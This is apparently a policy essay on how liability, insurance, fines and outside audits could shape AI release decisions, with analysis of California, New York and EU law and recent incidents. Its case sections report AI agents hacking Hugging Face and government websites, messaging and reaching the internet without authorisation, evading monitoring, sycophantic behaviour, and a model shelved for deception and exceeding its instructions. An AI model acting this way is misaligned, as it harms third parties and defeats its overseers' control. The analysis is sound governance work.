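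Penalties in turn help reviewers, because a company that expects a large fine for deceiving them has less to gain from hiding a bad result. Penalties can also make employees more willing to talk. Ayres and Braithwaite describe safety directors at coal mines who took an inspector aside, explained that head office had refused to pay for a repair, and asked the inspector to insist on it. A nursing home administrator said that without inspectors, the staff would have no power over the owner. A tester at an AI company who wants two more weeks before a launch could use an evaluator in the same way, provided the evaluator's objection could have consequences for the company.

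According to Ayres and Braithwaite, inspectors who start with friendly persuasion learn far more than those who start with tough enforcement, and they can use what they learn if they later have to punish someone.

### Insurance as a form of inspection

Insurance can turn the distant threat of liability into a premium that an AI company pays every year. An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has a reason to inspect the company before setting the premium, and to lower it if the company becomes safer.

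The price of liability insurance can also reveal a risk that a developer's staff have come to treat as normal. Suppose a developer wants $10 billion of cover against a catastrophe for which it would certainly be liable. Its staff put the chance at 1 in 100,000, so they expect a premium of about $100,000. If the insurer's own experts put the chance at 1 in 100, the insurer will ask for at least $100 million. Directors might ignore an evaluator's report, but they would probably want an explanation for a premium a thousand times larger than expected.

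Liability insurance can support outside review only if the insurer has its own estimate of the risk and the developer needs the cover. Nobody has a long record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium, and a developer could decline an expensive policy unless a law or a customer required one. The insurer also cares only about the harm it covers, so it will pay for less inspection than the full harm of a catastrophe would justify.

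Some insurers would rather not cover AI risks. When Brundage and colleagues published their auditing proposal in January 2026, insurers were waiting for governments to rule on requests for exclusions, clauses that remove particular losses from a policy. The proposal urges governments to approve or reject these requests quickly. It also recommends that government contracts require frontier developers to have explicit cover for AI risks.

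If an exclusion removed a developer's cover under its general policy, the developer would have more of its own money at stake and might have to buy a specialized policy from an insurer that inspects more closely. But if it bought nothing, victims could collect only what the company could pay.

### Records that become evidence

Lawsuits can obstruct review because, as Arlen and Kraakman showed, a company may do better by not looking for problems that could be used against it. An AI developer might log fewer anomalies, route them through its lawyers, or refuse to share near misses with competitors. These responses do more harm when risk has become normalized than when rule-breaking is calculated, because people who have stopped noticing a danger need the record to see it again.

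Legal protection can remove this fear, but its effect depends on who receives it. Aviation's reporting system spares a pilot some penalties for an honest mistake without cancelling what an airline owes to victims. Brundage and colleagues want safe harbours for safety researchers and auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice, designed to leave no gap in liability. A legislature could also keep a voluntary anomaly report out of court while letting victims prove the same facts from test logs. These protections encourage people to look for problems without reducing a developer's liability for a dangerous release.

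Protecting the audited company itself is riskier. Suppose the company in the $400 million example can pay all $100 billion, and victims would normally win half the time. It then expects to pay $500 million, so it holds back the release. The table shows how this might change if an auditor's certificate gave the company different kinds of protection. The victims' chances of winning are invented.

| Legal effect of the certificate | Victims' chance of winning | What the company expects to pay | Does it release? |
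|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | $500 million | No |
| The court considers the audit along with other evidence | 45% | $450 million | No |
| The court presumes that the company took care, unless victims show otherwise | 25% | $250 million | Yes |
| Complete defence | 0% | Nothing | Yes |

A complete defence would still be acceptable if certification made the model much safer. For example, if certification cut the chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.3%, the expected harm would be $300 million, less than the release is worth. Whether the defence is acceptable therefore depends on how strict the certifier is.

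### The changes to California's SB 813

California's legislature considered several of these options in one bill. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the March 2025 version would have let the state's attorney general designate private organizations to certify AI models and applications. If a certified system injured someone or damaged property, certification would have been a complete defence, except against claims of intentional misconduct. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier.

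Supporters, who included academics and civil society experts, argued that AI changes too fast for ordinary agencies to regulate. They said independent experts could update standards more quickly, and legal protection would give companies a reason to meet those standards.

Consumer lawyers who opposed the protection pointed out that a company can already tell a court that it met a good standard, so the protection would matter most when the standard was bad. The committee's analysis gave the example of a company that notices serious faults in a certified self-driving system and uses it anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer for negligence. Opponents also argued that the exception for intentional misconduct gave companies a reason not to investigate the certified systems they used, since harm from faults they didn't know about could not count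 as intentional, and that certifiers competing for clients might lower their standards.

These objections are persuasive, especially the one about investigation. The bill would have given companies a legal defence for getting an outside review, then discouraged them from investigating further. The senator behind it, Jerry McNerney, agreed in April 2025 to replace the defence with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care, which victims could rebut with evidence.

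By January 2026, the bill had become a plan for a state commission on AI standards, as the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) describes. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) records the debate that July. Supporters liked that a standing body could revise its standards without a new law. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. TechNet, a technology trade group, feared that companies would face conflicting state standards, and BSA, which represents software companies, warned in August that California's standards might diverge from international ones.

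The governor signed a much weaker bill on 9 September 2026. Its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), contains neither a commission nor a presumption of care. A state agency has until January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers don't have to hire one, but those that do may pay market rates as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

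The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney calls this the first such law in the country and says it takes effect on 1 January. CIO Dive reports that the governor also signed a companion bill, AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

The final version barely weakens deterrence, but it gives companies little reason to submit to an audit. A calculating company can decline one, and a company that has come to see a risk as normal may see no need for an auditor.

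Other legislators have proposed compulsory audits. According to the Assembly committee, the Illinois legislature had passed one such bill, SB 315, by the end of May 2026. It would require frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to hire an outside auditor every year and give the auditor all the material it reasonably needs. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would require audits by licensed verification organizations and let a federal centre refer problems to the attorney general for enforcement. These referrals would connect review to penalties, which SB 813 does not do.

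### Five questions for reading an AI law

The table compares the first and last versions of SB 813 on five questions about how a law combines the two remedies.

| Question | March 2025 version | Version signed in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who looks? | Private certifiers that the attorney general designates | Auditors that a state agency designates, if the developer hires one |
| With what access? | Each certifier's plan must cover the disclosure of risks and incidents | The act gives auditors no right of access |
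| Who can stop a release? | Nobody, though a certifier can withdraw its certificate | Nobody |
| What does lying or ignoring a finding cost? | Possible loss of the certificate and its legal protection | The act sets no penalty for the developer |
| Who pays for harm? | Often the victim, if the system was certified | The developer, if the victim wins under ordinary law |

Who reviews a release and what they can see matter most when a company has come to see a risk as normal. If the law lets the company choose the reviewer and the documents, the review may only repeat the company's own view. Penalties for lying and liability for harm matter most when the company is weighing gains against losses. Their effect then depends on how they compare with what it could gain from the release and what it can afford to pay.

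Managers may release a model over a reviewer's objections just as readily when they sincerely disagree as when they expect to profit. The power to stop a release matters in both cases, because a fine or a damages award would come after the model was already in use.

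## Recent AI release decisions and what each remedy would have done

In April 2025, managers at OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o despite doubts from reviewers on the company's own staff. At the time, GPT-4o powered most conversations in ChatGPT.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI launched its GPT-4o update on 24 and 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April because it had made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of the decision to launch. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy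 in GPT-4o for some time, but no launch test measured it. Managers had only the testers' impressions as a reason to hold the update back, and they launched it because users liked it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

Most of this fits normalized risk. In the year since GPT-4o's launch, OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, and it expected this one to be too subtle to need an announcement. OpenAI's launch process could block a model for giving dangerous help to a malicious user, but it used tests for deception mostly to track progress. Managers who trusted the numbers were following the process. Each change in the update had also looked beneficial on its own, and OpenAI thinks the changes may have caused the problem together.

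A calculating company might have made the same choice, since users' approval is worth money, and one of the changes trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. But OpenAI withdrew the update within days, and its account gives no sign that anyone had expected harm. OpenAI wrote that account after the failure became public, so the messages between testers and managers would be better evidence.

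An outside reviewer who repeated the company's safety tests would probably have passed the update. One who interviewed the testers would have heard their doubts, and might have asked why nobody was measuring a risk that staff had been discussing for months. An anomaly log would have helped more. If OpenAI had scored every version for sycophancy and set a limit in advance, the testers' concern could have shown up as a score that managers had to explain. The company has since added sycophancy tests to its launch process and promised to let testers' doubts block a launch even when the measurements look good.

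The user trial could not have replaced such a test. If an update seriously harmed one user in 100,000, a trial with 50,000 people would more likely than not produce no cases. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and the same update would seriously harm 5,000 of them.

Regulators would have had little basis for a fine, because none had set a limit on how agreeable a chatbot could be. A user harmed during those few days could have sued, but would have struggled to prove that the update caused the harm. The prospect of such lawsuits might still have led directors to ask for the missing test months earlier, especially under strict liability.

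### Late safety reports for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, Google's name for a system card. The company had promised the White House in 2023, and governments at a Seoul summit in 2024, to report publicly on the safety of its most capable models. A Google executive told TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that the company had already tested the model for safety, and that the card would follow when the model became generally available. Google published a short card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and outside experts complained that it left out too much for them to judge the risk. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise, which the company denied.

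xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had also signed the Seoul commitments. It released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a safety report, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it publicly. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. It published a model card on 20 August, 42 days after the release.

These delays look more deliberate than the GPT-4o decision. A company knows when it plans to launch and whether the report is ready, and Google and xAI risked only criticism by being late. But Google's label "experimental" may also have made a missing card seem ordinary to its staff, even though the company opened the model to users of its free app within a week. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card that April, saying it was not a frontier model. Employees who saw several competitors release models without reports could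 have known about the promises and still thought of the report as paperwork to finish after a launch, much as the electrical-equipment executives knew the law and thought little of breaking it. The public record doesn't show whether the companies weighed the risk of being late or just treated lateness as normal. A late report also doesn't show that a model was dangerous or untested.

A fine would have suited these cases best. Anyone can compare a model's release date with its report's date, so a late report would be hard to hide, and a fine slightly larger than what the company would lose by waiting would be enough to deter it. The company could still publish a thin report on time, and an outside reviewer could help by confirming which tests the company had completed before the launch.

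A public log of such delays would make it harder for them to grow from 22 days to 42 across the industry unnoticed. Private lawsuits would do little, because a missing report causes no injury that a court could easily measure.

The same dispute arose over OpenAI's Astra models in September 2026, this time involving a state law. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group. The group said OpenAI had not published the risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for the danger of losing control of a model.

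### The agent incidents of summer and autumn 2026

The incidents of 2026 mostly involved AI agents that companies were still training or testing, so the risky decision was often to let a test continue. OpenAI had several warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hashim's *Hacking is the least worrying part of OpenAI’s Australia incident* (2026) describes how slowly news of an earlier breach reached the Australian government.

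| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who learned of it then |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages in an unauthorised way and reaching the internet without permission | That team |
| 18 June | An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website on health spending | Apparently nobody at OpenAI |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff decided that the test could continue | The staff who responded |
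| 11 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI worked out what was happening about a week later |
| August | OpenAI's review found the Australian breach | OpenAI |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed a general address for reporting security problems | The Australian government |
| 16 September | OpenAI published six reports of misbehaviour, without the Australian breach | The public, about those six |
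| 23 September | Australia's prime minister announced the breach | The public |
| 25 September | OpenAI disclosed its agents' activity on US government websites | The public |

In the September disclosure, OpenAI said its agents had visited two Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) websites and used Census Bureau data. Huamani and Burke (2026) report in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* that the company found that only public information was involved and saw no sign of a security breach. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that in one case, agents copied information from the SEC and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked. OpenAI warned the agencies.

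Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI, separately found signs that OpenAI agents had tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. It also found activity aimed at other federal agencies and state governments, but could not clearly trace all of it to OpenAI.

Other companies had similar trouble. Anthropic and Meta said their models had hacked real systems during testing. Google discovered in July that its models had broken into other companies' systems in May, but didn't disclose this until the Wall Street Journal reported it in September.

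Normalized risk is the better explanation for what OpenAI did before the Hugging Face attack. One team saw the behaviour in May and another saw it again in June, but apparently nobody connected the two observations. The agents were being tested on hacking, so some hacking probably looked like part of the test. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around restrictions. The company would have gained little by letting one more test run, certainly much less than it lost from the attack. It has since conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

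OpenAI's silence after August is harder to excuse because it knew about the Australian breach by then. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September, and another executive met senior officials on 14 September, but Hashim found no sign that either mentioned it. The company then left the breach out of the reports it published on 16 September, although its new disclosure policy favoured publishing even when an incident's significance was uncertain. Earlier that month, it had acknowledged not disclosing another episode, in which its agents wrote to outside websites. Researchers had found about 17,000 of the agents' posts on a dormant German wiki, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

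The public evidence does not show whether this was calculated. It could have been, since the breach was embarrassing and OpenAI had meetings with the government it affected. But the security team may have considered an email to a general address the normal way to report a flaw, and the executives may never have heard of the breach. Hashim sees a company unable to control its agents, detect their misbehaviour in time or disclose it responsibly, which is closer to Kagan and Scholz's incompetent firm.

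A shared anomaly log could have made the biggest difference. If the staff who responded on 27 June had seen the May observation next to their own alert, they would have known that the behaviour had lasted a month. They still had two weeks to stop the test before the attack. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September, should help in future, but it mainly concerns what the company will investigate and disclose, while the staff on call in June needed the record while the test was still running.

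An evaluator working inside OpenAI might also have connected the warnings, but the three researchers who came in after the attack had little chance to. Jackson and Ford (2026) report in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that OpenAI limited these researchers to events between 26 June and 13 July. That period began a month after the first observation and eight days after the Australian breach. Transluce and the researchers who found the wiki posts worked from traces on the open internet, which OpenAI could not redact. Such outsiders can detect that a company has disclosed too little, but only after its agents have reached other people's systems.

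California could not have fined OpenAI for the hacks under its main AI safety law, which didn't cover them, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI had opposed that law but later asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). A fine for late notice might have led OpenAI to notify Australia sooner. It sent its email 84 days after the breach and at least ten days after learning of it. Starting the notice deadline when a company learns of an incident gives it a reason not to look for incidents, but starting it at the incident itself means fining the company for delays it could not have known about.

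Ordinary damages for the Australian breach would be small, because the agent got no particularly sensitive information. Weil would add punitive damages for a near miss like this if the same weakness could have led to something much worse. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI for making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). A deception claim fits the silence after August better than the missed warnings before July, when staff seem to have misjudged what they saw.

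### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI's own staff found the problem, and its managers acted on it without an order from any outside body.

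OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models the week before, and that it expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be much better at working without human help. Jackson (2026) adds in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that OpenAI's developer conference was the next day and that some users responded to the news of the cancellation by promising to switch to Anthropic.

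But OpenAI was also under unusual pressure to hold back. Three days before the announcement, it had disclosed its agents' activity on US government websites, and within hours it had paused training of its latest models for the second time in three months. Australia's prime minister had just complained to Altman about the late notice. California had been formally investigating the Hugging Face attack since August and served a subpoena on the company that week, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Alabama had sent one in August. On the day of the announcement, the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, had carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

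The federal government was not part of this pressure. President Trump said that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

The decision is good evidence that internal review can stop a release, but the motive is hard to infer from it. Staff who sincerely thought the model unsafe would have shelved it, and so would managers who cared only about money, if they feared that another incident during the investigations would cost more than a delay. Some critics suspected a publicity stunt, but Jackson doubts this because investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models.

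Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but argues that no private company should make it, since a competitor might choose differently. An outside body with the power to stop releases would reduce that danger. It would still have needed the alignment tests that revealed the problem, and OpenAI ran those tests.

OpenAI's next release decision may show more about its standards. The company plans to build later versions from the same base model, which may be why Ortutay (2026), in *A timeline of developments in AI safety*, calls this decision a delay while other reports call it a cancellation. A later version might pass because it behaves better, or because it has learned to recognise the tests. Jackson reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was more prone to deception than previous models. If a new version only has to do no worse than the last release, GPT-6 Astra's record makes that a low standard. An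 anomaly log with a fixed limit would show whether the standard had changed, and an outside evaluator could run tests that the developers had not used in training.

A fine or lawsuit over a model that nobody outside the company has used would serve little purpose, though the threat of one may already have discouraged the company from releasing it.

### The loosening of safety frameworks

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework, originally committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, removed the promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. The new policy separates the steps Anthropic will take alone from those it thinks the whole industry should take. It also adds regular risk reports and a public plan for improving safety.

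Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense while competitors were racing ahead. The company argues that if the more careful developers stop, the less careful ones will set the pace. It also said that tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and that one company might not be able to provide the strictest safeguards alone.

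OpenAI's framework, revised in April 2025, similarly allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and judges that the overall risk will not rise meaningfully. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic also narrowed a security requirement so that it no longer covered some company insiders.

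Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, told TechCrunch that Anthropic had dropped its most important safety commitment. He complained that AI companies had resisted binding rules by promising to govern themselves and then abandoned the promises. On this reading, a company keeps a commitment only until it starts to hurt the business, as the amoral calculator would if nobody could enforce the commitment.

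Normalized risk can also explain this history. In 2023, Anthropic's staff thought it reasonable to promise to stop even if no one else did. Over the next three years, competitors kept releasing stronger models and no catastrophe followed, so the promise may have come to seem unrealistic. Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft of the new policy, told TIME he was concerned about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm.

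Kaplan's argument about competitors could also be correct, in which case the change was neither a lapse of perception nor a betrayal. The argument is hard to test because every developer can say the same about the others. An outside reviewer could at least ask what evidence would persuade Anthropic to stop, and record the answer before the next model was released. A fine for breaking a published framework would not have applied, since the company changed the framework first. Such a fine might also encourage developers to promise less. A law that set the minimum requirements itself, or required an outside body to approve any loosening, would avoid this problem.

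Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026, about two weeks before the new policy appeared. In his public letter, he described how hard it was to let values govern actions, and constant pressure to set aside what mattered most. He didn't name a release or a rule, so his account could describe people who knew they were compromising or people for whom compromise had become routine.

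Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who left OpenAI the same month over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT, was more specific. She expected the first advertisements to follow the company's principles, but wrote in the New York Times that the advertising business would create strong incentives for the company to override its own rules later. She was predicting calculated rule-breaking, though over advertising rather than catastrophic risk.

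Both accounts are useful evidence about pressure, but they come from people who resigned in protest and so still saw a problem. They can't show how the colleagues who stayed understood the same decisions.

Outside writers have also applied each explanation to the industry. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (December 2025), the security researcher Johann Rehberger borrows Vaughan's term to argue that companies have grown used to trusting the unreliable output of AI agents because nothing terrible has happened yet. In a 2026 opinion article in Fortune, a protester against the AI race argues instead that building systems that could go rogue and kill people amounts to the crime of endangerment, that prosecution should be an option, and that "everyone else is doing it" is no excuse. That moral judgment is reasonable, but Vaughan would expect people who behave like everyone around them to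 overlook the threat of prosecution.

### Which internal records would separate the explanations

For each disputed decision, the table lists the records most likely to show what people understood before they acted.

| Decision | Records to read | Sign of normalized risk | Sign of calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launching the GPT-4o update | Testers' notes and the launch discussion | Managers treat the doubts as a matter of taste | Managers expect harm and launch for the sake of growth |
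| Releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 before their safety reports | Launch schedules and drafts of the reports | Nobody mentions the public promise | Someone mentions it, and a manager decides that breaking it will cost little |
| Telling Australia late | Messages about the August finding, briefings for the September meetings | Staff file the breach as a routine flaw | Someone removes it from a briefing or from the list of reports |
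| Loosening a safety framework | Drafts of the new policy and the test results available at the time | Drafters call the old limit unrealistic without looking at the results | Drafters note that a coming model would fail the old limit |

The records might also show a mixture, such as a manager who mentions the promise, says that no competitor keeps it, and launches without thinking about a penalty.

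The most useful record for explaining why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra would be the date on which it set the level of deception it would not accept. If OpenAI set that limit before the tests, it was probably applying a standard. If the limit first appears in messages about the state investigations, deterrence was probably much of the reason for the decision.

A company can refuse to show these records to an evaluator, but a subpoena can compel it to produce them. Several state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve its documents about the Hugging Face attack. Getting the records this way may take a long time, as it did in the Pinto case.

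## What the laws in force in California, New York and the EU assume

An investigator needs a subpoena to read most of a company's internal messages. But recent laws require frontier developers to record some of their safety decisions and publish them or send them to officials, even if no harm has occurred. California's law has applied since January 2026, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers in August 2026. A similar New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

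### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, was the first state law to require standardized safety disclosures from frontier developers, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), these large developers must

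- publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk
- publish a report with each new model that summarizes the risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using models inside the company, normally every three months
- report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

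A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could foreseeably help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. Violations include missing documents, unreported incidents, misleading statements about risk and failure to follow the company's own framework. The act sets no penalty for frontier developers below the revenue limit.

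A misleading statement is exempt if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. Managers who word a bad test result vaguely to protect a launch are not acting in good faith. Those who sincerely describe a risk as acceptable are, but they still have to show that their statement was reasonable. As with negligence, a court might accept the industry's usual practice as reasonable.

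SB 53 does not require outside review. A company's framework must describe its approach to using third parties, but the act doesn't specify how much they should do. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators removed compulsory independent audits, among other provisions, from earlier versions of the bill. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million and made the assessments of internal use confidential.

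SB 53 also gives victims of an AI disaster no new legal claim. SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to take steps to prevent others from misusing their models. The law firm Latham & Watkins says SB 53 imposes no such downstream liability.

### Incidents and whistleblowers under SB 53

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Pho reported that California said the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. Of the four kinds of critical safety incident in the act, two require death or bodily injury, and a third requires harm from a catastrophic risk.

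Only the fourth kind covers near misses. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during a test designed to elicit it doesn't count. The developer is the first to judge whether the risk has materially increased, and staff who have watched their models evade restrictions for years may rarely think it has. At the hypothetical company whose evasion rate rose gradually from 10% to 25%, each increase might have looked too small to report.

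The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway.

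*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes late amendments that narrowed who qualifies for whistleblower protection. Contractors lost protection, although they may do some of the testing. Other employees are still covered by California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of violations but may not protect reports of a worsening test score when no rule has been broken.

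The act's internal reporting channel may do more to address normalized risk. Large developers must let the same safety employees report concerns anonymously, give those employees monthly updates, and share the reports and responses with officers and directors at least quarterly. A tester's doubt can then reach the board without going through the release team, but only if the tester thinks the danger is serious enough to report.

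### New York's RAISE Act

The legislature's version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was stricter than the final law. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, it would have prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports her objection that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments she signed on 27 March 2026 removed the ban. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that they also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1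 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for each later one.

The ban would have let the state penalize a dangerous release before anyone was hurt. But the developer would have judged first whether a risk was unreasonable, and people who had come to see the risk as normal would have judged it reasonable. To enforce the ban against them, the state would have needed its own estimate of the risk, and therefore its own reviewers.

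The amended text, published by the New York State Senate, copies most of SB 53, including its definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident. It has no whistleblower protection and says that violations give private parties no right to sue.

New York's deadline for reporting incidents is shorter than California's and harder to avoid. A developer has 72 hours from when it decides that an incident has occurred, or from when it learns facts that would support a reasonable belief that one has. A developer whose staff have alarming logs but explain them away could therefore still miss the deadline. In California, a developer has 15 days from when it discovers an incident, so it has more room to argue that it had not yet discovered one.

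New York will also have a dedicated office in its Department of Financial Services. The large developers will pay for the office, in shares that the department sets, but will not choose the people who check them. The office will mostly read what developers send, but it can make rules requiring further reports and could use that power to demand a chart of the evasion rate of every model since the first.

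### The EU's rules for models with systemic risk

The EU AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Since August 2025, developers of these models have had to test them, reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market before August 2025.

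Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access through an API or other means, including source code. It can also require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

Before the Commission uses these last powers, its AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and the Commission can make any promises the developer offers legally binding. This resembles the lower levels of Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid. But the Commission does not approve models in advance, so the public may be exposed to the risk while the dialogue continues.

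The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentionally or negligently breaking the rules, supplying misleading information or refusing access to a model. Including negligence matters for normalized risk because it covers a company that sincerely thought its model was safe but should have known better.

### Exceptions in the EU's Code of Practice

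Most developers show that they comply with these rules by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025. Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that don't sign must show another way that they comply.

Under the safety chapter, each developer defines its own levels of risk and agrees not to release a model unless it judges the risk acceptable. It sends the AI Office a report on the model by the time of release, or in some cases up to 15 business days later. It also agrees to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the model, with two exceptions.

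A developer doesn't need an outside evaluator if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one whose risk it found acceptable. This saves scarce evaluators from repeating work on minor updates. But the exception depends on the company's own staff believing that little has changed, as a team that has come to accept a risk usually will. Small differences can also add up if the developer can keep replacing the reference model with a newer one.

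The other exception is for a developer that searches early but cannot find a qualified evaluator, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Because evaluators are scarce, companies may have good grounds to use this exception. Even when neither exception applies, the developer chooses the evaluator.

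For serious incidents, the Code sets deadlines that start when a developer learns that its model was involved:

- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

An attack like the one on Hugging Face fits the cybersecurity category better than it fits anything on California's list, though it is less clear that the duty covers a model the company is still testing.

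### Product liability in the EU

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable to compensate people harmed by defective products. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whereas the American court in the Garcia case had to decide for itself whether software was a product. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

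People can claim for death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to property or data that they don't use only for work. If a manufacturer fails to disclose evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court presumes that the product was defective, so concealing evidence at that stage can lose the company the case.

A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. The test is the objective state of knowledge, not what the manufacturer believed, so a developer whose staff had come to see a known danger as normal would still have to pay.

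The directive would do little about the $400 million release, because it covers only harm that has already occurred and adds no punitive damages for near misses. If an AI agent damaged a company's servers, the company would have to rely on national law, because businesses can't claim under the directive.

The AI Liability Directive, which the Commission proposed in September 2022, would have helped some of those excluded victims bring claims based on fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year.

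### The three laws compared

The table applies the five questions from the discussion of SB 813 to each law.

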